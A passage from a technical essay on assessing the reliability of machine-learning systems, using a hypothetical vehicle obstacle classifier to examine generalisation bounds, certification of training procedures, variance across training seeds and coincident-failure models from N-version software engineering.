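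A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of images is the same for both runs, since neither changed. In the run with random labels, the network made no training errors but failed on about 90 per cent of new images, so a correct bound cannot be much lower than 90 per cent, even for the network trained on the true labels. If the developers of the obstacle classifier replaced their labels with coin tosses and the network still fitted them, any such bound would be 50 per cent or more.

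Zhang and colleagues considered whether the bound might become useful with regularisation, which means measures that discourage a network from memorising. One such measure is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Most of the networks still fitted the random labels with weight decay on, although one called AlexNet did not. Without any regularisation, the networks trained on true labels did only somewhat worse on test images. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with two layers and 2n + d weights can give any labels to n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, that comes to 104,096 weights, about a tenth as many as the obstacle classifier has.

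This reveals a weakness in the bound rather than in the networks, which did well on the true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, concludes that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and that useful ones must also account for other facts, such as the size of the weights or how compressible they are.

### Narrowing the class to what training produces

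It is not enough for the bound to cover only the networks that the optimiser effectively chooses from, which may be a much smaller and simpler set than the full class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if this set were simple, its networks could not fit random labels, and training on such labels would have left errors. Theorists therefore developed bounds that depend on the weights that training produces, for example on how far they have moved from their random starting values.

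Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, updating the weights after each image. With ten times as many images, the test error fell to a little over a third of its earlier value, but two well-known bounds became almost five times larger. This happened because the weights moved further from their starting values as the data grew, and the bounds increase with that distance. The problem was less severe with larger batches. Still, a reliability figure is not much use to an assessor if it gets worse when more data improves the network.

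Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed cases in which uniform convergence fails even when the class includes only networks that the training procedure would produce, all of which perform well. In one case, the inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network learns to tell the inner sphere from the outer well. The researchers then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified all of these new points because the boundary it had learned bulged around each training point.

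On their own, the moved points look like any other random sample from the two spheres. A uniform convergence bound must hold for every network in the class on nearly every sample, including this network on this sample. The network's observed failure rate here is 100 per cent and its true failure probability is close to zero, so the margin must be close to 100 per cent. Excluding a few unlucky samples doesn't help, because each network has its own bad sample and the bound can exclude only one small set of samples, which must be the same for all networks.

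In this failure, the network looks much worse on the bad sample than it really is, whereas a safety assessor worries about networks that look better than they are. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to a bound that limited only how much better a network can look than it is. They add that existing techniques don't produce such a bound, and that in their examples even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually present as one-sided, are nearly vacuous. They also leave open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, and suggest other tools such as algorithmic stability, which concerns how much the result of training depends on single examples.

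Nagarajan and Kolter also give a simpler example, in which the classifier consists of a useful part and a part that only reflects noise in the training data. Deleting the noisy part leaves a classifier that still works and has a non-vacuous bound. They don't count this as an explanation of why the original classifier works, but an assessor doesn't need that explanation if the developers can ship the simplified classifier instead.

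### PAC-Bayes bounds and the average network

PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a probability distribution over networks. The developers fix one distribution, the prior Q⁰, before looking at the images used to compute the bound. Training then produces a second distribution, Q, typically by adding a little random noise to each trained weight. The system draws a new set of weights from Q for each image and labels the image with the resulting network.

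Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, use the following version. With confidence 1 − δ,

L(Q) ≤ (√(L̂(Q) + B) + √B)², where B = (KL(Q‖Q⁰) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n.

Here L(Q) is the average failure probability of networks drawn from Q, and L̂(Q) is their average failure rate on the n images. KL(Q‖Q⁰), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the prior and replaces the ln N of the finite-class bound. If a network still works when noise is added to its weights, only the first digits of each weight matter, and the divergence can be far smaller than one would expect from the number of weights.

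If the randomised obstacle classifier made no errors on 50,000 images, the bound would be 2 × (KL + 9.1)/50,000. For the bound to be as low as 1 in 1,000, the KL divergence would have to be about 16 or less.

The bound therefore depends heavily on the prior. For example, *Information on trajectories* (2026) reports bounds for a network with noise in only its last layer, whose average loss on held-out data was 0.078. For the same network and data, the bound was 41.7 with a prior centred on zero and 0.153 with a prior centred on already trained weights. Even with the better prior, the divergence was 206.8, about thirteen times the limit for the obstacle classifier.

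Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues credit Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with the first non-vacuous bounds for networks that have more weights than training examples. For their own bounds, they trained the prior on part of the data, trained Q on all of it, and calculated the bound from the part not used to train the prior. They tested small networks on four data sets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples. The bounds were competitive with those from held-out tests, and the method had an advantage when data were scarce. For example, removing 98 per cent of one data set leaves about 92 examples. Holding out a tenth of these leaves nine for the test, and even if the network labels all nine correctly, the upper limit on its error rate can be no lower than 28 per cent.

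The method still holds out some images when choosing the prior, and its strength depends on this. In effect, the developers train a network on some of the data and check it on the rest, and only the further changes that training makes loosen the bound. This is a sensible way to use a small data set, but the bound's strength comes much more from evidence about particular trained weights than from knowledge of the architecture.

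A PAC-Bayes bound also limits only an average. Bernstein (2023) points out in *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* that such bounds give no guarantee about any individual network. If 99 networks out of 100 never fail and the remaining one always does, the average failure probability is 1 per cent. A vehicle that draws new weights for each image would fail on 1 image in 100. If the engineers draw one network and freeze it, they have a 1 per cent chance of shipping the one that always fails. When the average is at most 0.1 per cent, a single drawn network has at most a one in ten chance of a failure probability above 1 per cent. The transfer premise thus holds for the randomised system but only weakly for a frozen network.

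Recent bounds are still far too loose for the obstacle classifier. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, report what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, the photographs that Zhang and colleagues had used nine years earlier. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (preprint, October 2026) claims a bound of 8.78 per cent for an image-type network with 4.2 million weights, where a conventional PAC-Bayes bound gives 946.8 per cent. Other researchers have hardly had time to check this claim. Even if the bound is correct, it is more than ten times the network's measured test error of 0.82 per cent. A tester could support the same limit, at 95 per cent confidence, if the network labelled 33 random images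 correctly.

### Compression bounds for language models

Compression bounds use the idea of a short description directly, and they apply to a single network with fixed weights. When the network makes some training errors, the formula becomes

failure probability ≤ training failure rate + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples. For the obstacle classifier with its 1,000-bit description, the margin is about 8.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 when the calculation can assume no training errors.

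*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to GPT-2, a family of early language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. The researchers treated each document as one independent example. To keep the description short, they started from random weights, which a computer can reproduce from a seed, and trained only a small set of numbers that determined how the weights changed. They then rounded those numbers coarsely.

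The later paper *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts individual tokens as data. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so the researchers replaced the usual inequality with one for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. Their larger data set has 1.2 trillion tokens, enough for the bounds to stay informative even when a model takes billions of bits to describe. They could therefore compute bounds for published models whose weights other people had already rounded to about two bits each. The bounds limit how often a model's most likely next token is wrong.

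| Model | What counts as one example | Upper limit on wrong next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, uncompressed | document | 100% (vacuous) |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, compressed during training | document | 96.41% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded after training | token | 74.82% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, rounded to 2 bits | token | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, rounded to 2 bits | token | 58.26% |

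Random guessing would be wrong 99.99 per cent of the time, so the 96.41 per cent bound proves that the compressed GPT-2 learned something. But the guarantee covers only the compressed model, and compression made it much worse. On new text it needed an average of 10.53 bits to encode each token, compared with 4.35 for the uncompressed model, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

Counting tokens largely removes this conflict, since the LLaMA2 models in the table write good text. At two bits per weight, the length of the description weakens the guarantee by roughly 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight model and 20 for the 70-billion-weight one. This is why the larger model has the weaker guarantee, although it probably predicts text better. The penalty would stay about the same if the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better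 With Scale* (2025) argues that larger models have better guarantees when developers match the amount of training data to the model's size.

Changing from documents to tokens narrows the guarantee. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the token bound covers only contexts that already occur in the data, with a new next token drawn for each. For the obstacle classifier, this would be like a guarantee for only the 50,000 scenes already on file, allowing that somebody might label them differently a second time. Lotfi and colleagues also found that a quantity similar to the one they bound correlates very closely with performance on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. That makes the bound more informative, but the correlation was observed in only a few models and is not part of the theorem.

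Next-token error is also a poor measure of failure. Many sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, so a model can mispredict a token and still write a true and useful sentence. It can also predict every token of a common falsehood correctly.

### Bounds for the network that developers want to ship

Several researchers have tried to give a guarantee for the original network instead of a compressed or randomised one. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) does this with a surrogate, a separate model that is easier to bound. The original network can fail only on inputs where the surrogate also fails or where the two models give different answers. Its failure probability is therefore at most the surrogate's failure probability plus the probability that the two disagree, which can be measured on unlabelled inputs.

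Suppose the developers train a surrogate for the obstacle classifier, and the surrogate has a 1,000-bit description and a bound of 1.4 per cent on its failure rate. They run both networks on 30,000 unlabelled images drawn independently from normal use and find no disagreement. This limits the disagreement rate to about 0.01 per cent, so the original network fails on at most 1.41 per cent of images, at a combined confidence of at least 90 per cent. The method is attractive because unlabelled camera images are easy to collect, but the limit it gives for the original network can never be lower than the surrogate's.

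*Escaping Parameter Space*, another preprint from October 2026, also targets the exact network in use. It bounds a simple classifier that reads the network's internal representation of each input, then extends the result to the network by measuring how well the two agree. The bound on the simple classifier uses its error on held-out data, so the method loses one of the main attractions of a class bound, which is that it needs no held-out data.

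### What even a tight bound leaves out

Suppose a theorem did show that the obstacle classifier fails on at most 1 image in 1,000, and that the images in use still come from the training distribution. The classifier could still miss every person in a wheelchair if such people appear in fewer than 1 image in 1,000.

The limit on the error rate can also hide serious failures when most images are harmless. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) distinguishes a guarantee over all images from a guarantee over the images that contain a person. If 1 image in 100 shows a pedestrian, a classifier can miss one pedestrian in ten and still fail on only 1 image in 1,000. A guarantee over pedestrian images would expose this, but it needs enough of them for a useful estimate.

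Bastani also has a more basic objection. Learning theory often states its results by comparing the trained network with the best network in the class:

failure probability of the trained network ≤ failure probability of the best network + a margin.

The margin shrinks with enough data, but the theory puts no limit on how often the best network fails. We can therefore deduce from the architecture only that the trained network will detect pedestrians about as well as that architecture allows, which may not be well. If the camera's resolution is too low to show a distant child, every network in the class will miss the child.

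This objection rules out judging the obstacle classifier from its architecture before training, but it is weaker after training. If the trained network makes few errors on the training images and the margin is small, then the developers have evidently found a good network in the class, though the evidence comes from measuring the trained network.

Bastani solves this by asking for a guarantee that at least one member of the class is certain to satisfy. The network scores how likely each image is to contain a person, and a warning sounds if the score reaches a threshold. At the lowest threshold, the warning sounds for every image, so no pedestrian goes undetected. The developers leave the network unchanged and use new labelled images to choose the threshold.

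The finite-class bound now works well because the class is tiny. With 1,000 possible thresholds, ln N is 6.9. To guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses at most 5 per cent of pedestrians, the developers need about 200 independent images of pedestrians and a threshold that misses none of them. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, they need about 9,900 images. The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. If the network's scores don't separate pedestrians well from lamp posts, the developers will have to set the threshold so low that the warning sounds almost all the time.

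## Judging the training procedure instead of the trained network

Bounds for a hypothesis class became tighter when theorists considered what training produces instead of everything the architecture could represent. An assessor can go further and judge the training procedure itself. The assessor would then argue that the developers' procedure reliably produces good networks, so the obstacle classifier it produced is probably good too.

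### Two failure probabilities

Luo and Barber distinguish the risk of a fitted model from the risk of an algorithm. Risk is the expected loss on a new example. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a correct one as 0, the risk is simply the failure probability. The risk of the fitted model, R(f), is therefore the failure probability of one trained network. The risk of the algorithm is

R(A, n) = E[R(f)],

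the average of R(f) over training sets of n examples and random seeds. For the obstacle classifier, n is 50,000. Luo and Barber don't claim that one quantity matters more than the other. Somebody about to deploy a network will usually care about R(f), and a researcher proposing a new training method will care about R(A, n).

The average may not describe any of the networks. Suppose 95 per cent of training runs give an obstacle classifier that fails on 1 image in 10,000, and 5 per cent give one that fails on 1 image in 10. The average is

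0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5 per cent, but no run produces a network with that failure probability. Nineteen networks in twenty are about fifty times better than the average, and the other one is about twenty times worse.

A short test shows whether a particular network is good or bad. On 300 random images, a bad network will fail about 30 times, while a good one has a 97 per cent chance of not failing. A test this short is enough only because the tester knows that the recipe produces just these two kinds of network. Without that knowledge, 300 images without a failure would support only an upper limit of 1 per cent on the network's failure rate.

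By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a positive value a is at most its mean divided by a. If the assessor knows only that a recipe's networks fail on 1 image in 1,000 on average, there is up to a 10 per cent chance (0.001/0.01) that a particular run produced a network that fails on at least 1 image in 100. If more than a tenth of the networks were that bad, they alone would push the average above 1 in 1,000. The average can't give a tighter limit, because one run in ten might produce a network that fails on 1 image in 100 and the other runs might produce perfect networks. The same reasoning applies to the randomised networks of PAC-Bayes bounds.

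An assessor can therefore infer that a network is good enough from its training procedure only if the procedure's average is much better than the network's requirement. To be 95 per cent sure from the average alone that the obstacle classifier meets its requirement of 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to know that the procedure's average is no more than 1 in 20,000.

### How much data it takes to certify a procedure

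The assessor must also find out the average. Luo and Barber consider black-box tests, in which the assessor can run the training procedure as often as they like, on real or simulated data, and examine the resulting networks, but can't analyse the training program. The assessor has N labelled examples in total and wants to certify that the average risk R(A, n) is below a limit τ. The test must be valid without assumptions, meaning that for every procedure and data distribution that give an average risk of τ or more, the probability of certification is at most α.

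Their main theorem limits how often such a test can certify a procedure that deserves it. If the loss is bounded, and there are infinitely many possible inputs or labels, then for any procedure with average risk R below τ,

chance of certifying ≤ α · (1 + (τ′ − R)/(Rmax − τ′))^(N/n).

Here Rmax is the highest risk any function could have on this data, and τ′ = τ(1 + (1/α − 1)/N), which is almost equal to τ when N is large. The formula applies only when τ′ is below Rmax, and the chance of certifying cannot exceed 1.

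The exponent N/n matters most. Suppose the developers of the obstacle classifier have 100,000 labelled images and train on 50,000, so N/n is 2, and their training procedure always produces a perfect network. With α at 5 per cent and τ at 1 in 1,000, the theorem limits the chance of certifying the procedure to 5.01 per cent. An assessor who ignored the data and certified one procedure in twenty at random would have almost the same chance of certifying it.

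A very simple test performs almost as well as any test can. The assessor divides the data into batches of n + 1 examples, trains a new network on n examples from each batch, tests it on the one left over, and counts the failures. For the obstacle classifier, the acceptance test required 2,995 images without a failure. This test requires 2,995 batches without a failure, each containing 50,001 images, or about 150 million labelled images in total. Cross-validation, resampling and simulated data can't reduce this by much, because the theorem covers them all.

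A hidden flaw in the training procedure illustrates why so much data is necessary. Suppose 1 in 50 million images is of a kind that ruins training, so that any network trained on a set containing one fails on everything. A training set of 50,000 images has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an image. Even if every other run gives a perfect network, the procedure's average failure probability is 1 in 1,000. Developers with 100,000 images will almost certainly have none of this kind, so retraining on different selections of those images won't reveal the flaw. They would need about 150 million images for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But if the network in the vehicle was trained without such an image, the flaw doesn't affect it, and an ordinary test of 2,995 images can show that it is good.

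With black-box methods, judging the class can be far harder than judging one network, although the usual case for judging the class assumes that general knowledge reduces the need for testing. Here the assessor would need about 50,000 times as many labelled images, and could still conclude rather little about the network in the vehicle using Markov's inequality. An average of 1 in 20,000 would be low enough to judge that network, but certifying it would take about 3 billion labelled images.

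The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the obstacle classifier, because the classifier's images can take only finitely many forms. But getting around the theorem this way would require trying the procedure on every possible training set, which nobody could do. A more important limit is that the theorem covers only conclusions that must be valid without assumptions. An assessor who has good reason to rule out hidden flaws like the one above can manage with much less data, though the conclusion is then only as good as that reason.

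The assessor can also judge the procedure more narrowly, by keeping the 50,000 training images fixed and varying only the seed. The developers can train 2,995 networks this way and test each on a different held-out image. If none fails, the average failure rate over seeds is at most 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This takes a great deal of computing but no more labels than the acceptance test. The developers could instead use the same held-out images to test the one network they intend to ship.

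### Whether stability helps

Luo and Barber measure algorithmic stability by training with and without one example and comparing the losses on a new input. Their measure, β, is the average absolute difference between the two losses when the example removed is the one that matters most. For a classifier, β is the chance that removing that example changes whether a new image is labelled correctly.

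Stability seems to be what the assessor needs, because if no single image matters much, different training sets ought to give similar networks. For procedures without a random seed, Luo and Barber show that

E|R(f) − R(A, n)| ≤ 2nβ.

If β is far below 1/n, the fitted model's risk is close to the procedure's average, and testing one network is enough to evaluate the procedure.

But because n is large, β must be tiny. For the formula to put the two risks within 1 in 2,000 of each other on average, removing one training image must change the outcome on at most 1 new image in 200 million. Luo and Barber prove that assuming only that β is at most 2/n, which is 1 in 25,000 for the obstacle classifier, leaves exactly the same limit on certification as assuming no stability at all. Assuming stability therefore helps only when the procedure is so nearly deterministic that the distinction between procedure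 and network hardly matters.

An assessor also cannot easily establish stability by experiment. Luo and Barber adapted the framework of *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021) and describe that paper's result as another proof of hardness. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) extends the hardness result to tests with a limited computing budget, even if the tester knows the exact formula of every fitted model. Mathematicians can sometimes prove stability from the design of a procedure. Luo and Barber mention such proofs for several simple methods and for bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their outputs.

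### What cross-validation estimates

Developers commonly estimate reliability by cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divide their 50,000 images into ten parts, train a network on nine parts, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. They average the ten failure rates, then usually train a final network on all 50,000 images and install that one in the vehicle instead of any of the ten they tested.

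Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the cross-validation result estimates the average error over many training sets better than it estimates the error of the final model. Under their assumptions, once the inputs are fixed, the result is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the same data, so cross-validation on the same inputs with freshly drawn outputs would estimate that model's error equally well.

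This proof covers only linear models, and the effect matters most when the model has many inputs relative to the number of examples. If the number of inputs is small and fixed, the average error and the individual model's error get closer as the data grows, until the difference no longer matters. No comparable theorem covers deep networks, but there is still reason for caution about how developers use cross-validation, because they never test the final network on images it hasn't seen.

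The usual margins of error for cross-validation can also be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 examples of 1,000 measurements each. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. The standard formula treats the ten test results as independent, but they are correlated because each example is used for both training and testing. In this simulation, the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the width better.

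For the obstacle classifier, the simplest remedy is to check the final network on a held-out test set.

### How much networks from one procedure differ

Markov's inequality allows for the worst possible spread between runs. If real training runs give nearly identical networks, the assessor can learn much more from the average. Researchers can measure the spread by training repeatedly and changing only the seed.

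In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) judged the training procedures for several kinds of network. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but may behave differently on other data. They looked for such differences using stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to probe particular behaviour.

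They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned (continued training on a new task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same pretrained weights. The stress tests included ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

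| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on damaged ones, so the developers couldn't have used ordinary test results to pick the robust networks. Even on ordinary images, two ResNet-50 networks with almost equal accuracy gave different labels to 16 per cent of the images.

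The table also gives some support for judging the procedure. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and the networks differed from each other by only a few points. An assessor who had tested two or three of them could safely have predicted that the next one would do badly. Networks trained by the same procedure can share weaknesses even though they differ in other ways, and knowing the procedure is good evidence about the shared weaknesses.

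D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in networks for medical use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting values at the fine-tuning stage. On photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data, performance varied more between the networks than it did on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs didn't easily explain this. Two versions of the obstacle classifier trained from different seeds might likewise perform equally well with the current camera but differently once the operator fits a new one.

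They also trained BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. When these networks rated how similar two sentences were, their agreement with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their ratings and the actual share of women in various professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The same training procedure had produced some networks that relied heavily on gender stereotypes and others that relied on them much less.

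In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found even larger differences in a property that matters for safety. They trained ten small networks on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and ran a program that tries to prove, for a given image, that no slight change to its pixels will change the network's label. At one level of permitted change, the program succeeded on 54.3 per cent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but Le and Cao kept them close together by stopping each training run when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy. They also limited each proof to five minutes, so some of the variation in the program's success rate may reflect how hard a network is to analyse rather than how easily its label changes.

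Le and Cao warn against simply picking the seed with the best result. They divided their 100 test images into halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the digits the correlation was at least 0.966, but for photographs of frost on Mars it was as low as 0.31. A network may therefore look unusually robust on one set of images partly by chance.

On ordinary data, however, Jordan (2023), whom Le and Cao cite, found that seeds which did better on one test set did no better on average on another, with a correlation of only 3.1 per cent. Most of the apparent differences in accuracy came from the choice of test images, and the networks' true failure probabilities were close together. For such a procedure, the average failure rate across networks is a good guide to any one network's failure probability, as long as the conditions don't change.

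Language models show much the same contrast. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that across five training runs of models with 300 million weights, the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text overall, had a standard deviation of about 0.008. *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, likewise concludes that language modelling is largely stable, with some exceptions.

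The exceptions can involve whole abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the Pythia language model continues a repeated sequence, using ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the small models never learned the task, while others of the same size did. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at different points in training. Baherwani and colleagues scored each model on a single example, but report that larger samples confirm the pattern.

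Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a real case of one recipe producing two kinds of network. Training large models from scratch many times was too expensive, so they took a model with 500 million weights, randomised two of its final parts, and trained it further with 80 different seeds. The training data mixed news text with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the results split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because its models didn't produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. With more than 20 per cent questions, or with a model three times the size, the failing group disappeared.

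An average score over these 80 runs would have described neither group. The experiment also suggests that developers can sometimes remove the bad runs by changing the training procedure, if they do enough runs to notice them. A failure that occurs in 5 per cent of runs has a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in the first ten runs.

### When the procedure is the right thing to judge

If the developers of the obstacle classifier retrain it every month and ship each new network, the share of wrong labels over many years approaches the training procedure's average. That average may be the most useful figure for an operator who pays a fixed amount for each false alarm. For the procedure that produces a bad network 5 per cent of the time, the average would be 0.5 per cent, but about 98 per cent of the wrong labels would come in one month out of twenty.

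The developers can improve this average by making a test part of the procedure. Suppose they try each new network on 300 fresh images and discard it if it fails on any. They lose about 3 per cent of the good networks, but a bad one has practically no chance of passing, so the average for the networks they ship falls to about 1 in 10,000. This works well because the bad networks fail so often. If they failed on only 1 image in 200, more than a fifth of them would pass.

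Researchers comparing two training methods also need to judge procedures, since they want to know which method will work better for other people. Luo and Barber prove that comparing two procedures is subject to much the same limit as evaluating one. No black-box test can reliably identify the better method without assumptions, unless the researchers have many times more data than each training run uses.

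Researchers often settle for keeping the data fixed and varying the seed. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) compares two designs, EffVLA and OFT, for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Over five seeds, EffVLA succeeded on 79.0 per cent of tasks on average and OFT on 77.9 per cent, and EffVLA was ahead with every seed. However, OFT is ahead in 6 of the 25 possible pairs of one EffVLA network and one OFT network. Somebody choosing between two finished networks should therefore test both, even if one comes from the better procedure.

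A comparison based on one run of each method can easily mislead. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes comparing recipes for fine-tuning a language model without checking how much the results of one recipe varied. Repeating the training with only the seed changed produced variation about twice as large as the usually quoted error bar, which doesn't reflect differences between training runs.

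An assessor who must approve a training procedure before it has produced any network can examine the training program itself, which black-box tests don't allow. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that most bugs in such programs don't cause a crash. The program still produces a network, and its accuracy may look acceptable because nobody knows exactly how accurate the network would have been without the bug. They developed a tool that checks a training program before, during and after training for signs of common mistakes, such as unsuitable starting weights. They tested it on programs into which they had inserted faults and on 20 faulty programs written by other people, and it detected problems more accurately than a commercial debugger from Amazon.

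Such checks can find a flaw in the training procedure without millions of labelled images, because the assessor looks for the flaw's cause instead of waiting for a bad network to appear. They don't give a probability of failure, however, so developers still need to test each network that the approved procedure produces.

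## The record of similar systems as evidence about a new one

The obstacle classifier's developers may have trained similar ones before, and competitors may have sold similar products for years. To use the record of those systems as evidence, an assessor needs some account of how systems in the same family resemble one another. Engineers worked out such an account for hand-written programs in the 1980s, while studying whether several versions of the same program would fail together.

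### Why separately written programs fail on the same demands

Engineers often install three copies of a hardware part and use the majority output, because worn parts seldom fail at the same moment. N-version programming applies this idea to software. Separate teams write programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority answer. If three programs each failed independently on 1 demand in 1,000, at least two would fail on about 3 demands in a million.

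Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why such figures are usually too optimistic. They treat a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for the specification. For each demand x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on x. Later researchers call θ the difficulty function. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen measured it for real programs in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*. A demand is difficult in this sense if many programmers get it wrong, whatever the reason.

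The average failure probability of a randomly drawn program is the average difficulty of the demands, E[θ]. Now draw two programs independently. On a particular demand x, both fail with probability θ(x)², because the teams worked separately. Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a demand would be (E[θ])². The actual probability also includes the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every demand is equally difficult.

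Suppose every obstacle classifier correctly labels the same 99 per cent of images, and a tenth of all classifiers mislabel each remaining image. The average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Two classifiers drawn independently both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² of images, or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent, even though neither developer copied from the other.

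Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect with assumed figures, in which about 99 per cent of demands cause no program to fail and the hardest ones cause 10 per cent of programs to fail. With these figures, a single program fails on about 2 demands in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs lowers this failure rate roughly a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. To get below 1 failure in a billion demands, engineers would need 17 programs instead of 5. Voting can even do harm, because a larger panel is more likely to contain a wrong majority on a demand that causes 60 per cent of programs to fail.

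The formula describes an average over many pairs of programs. Two particular programs may have no failures in common, but Eckhardt and Lee point out that this would not refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses would not prove a coin biased.

Experiments have supported the general prediction. Ganssle describes one by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, published in 1986, in which 27 programmers each wrote a version of a program from the same requirements. The experimenters ran a million tests on each version, and many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that using several versions clearly brings some improvement, but that engineers disagree about how much and find it hard to measure how dependent the versions' failures are on one another in a particular system.

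Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method A and B then has its own difficulty function, and

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two systems may fail together less often than independent ones would. This can happen if fog is hard for a camera and easy for a radar, while metal fences are hard for the radar and easy for the camera. Testing can reduce such differences. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging by developers makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

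### From a family's record to a prior

Littlewood and Miller also showed that choosing a demand and choosing a program play exactly mirrored roles in the model. One can therefore swap them. Let F be the failure probability of a randomly drawn program, and give that program two independent demands. It fails on both with probability

E[F²] = (E[F])² + Var(F).

If programs in the family differ in reliability, one that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again, whereas if all were equally reliable (zero variance), an assessor would learn nothing about the next demand from a failure on this one. The spread within a family therefore determines how much an assessor can learn about a new member by testing it.

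Statisticians call the distribution of F before any test of the new member a prior. Suppose that 95 per cent of a family's members fail on 1 demand in 10 million and 5 per cent fail on 1 demand in 10,000. An assessor tests a new member on 1,000 random demands and sees no failure. A bad member has a 90.5 per cent chance of passing this test and a good one passes almost certainly, so the chance that the new member is bad is now

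(0.05 × 0.905) / (0.05 × 0.905 + 0.95 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.045.

The test lowered the chance that the system is bad only from 5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. An assessor who says the system is 95 per cent likely to be good is relying almost entirely on the record of similar systems. The table repeats the calculation for families with other shares of bad members.

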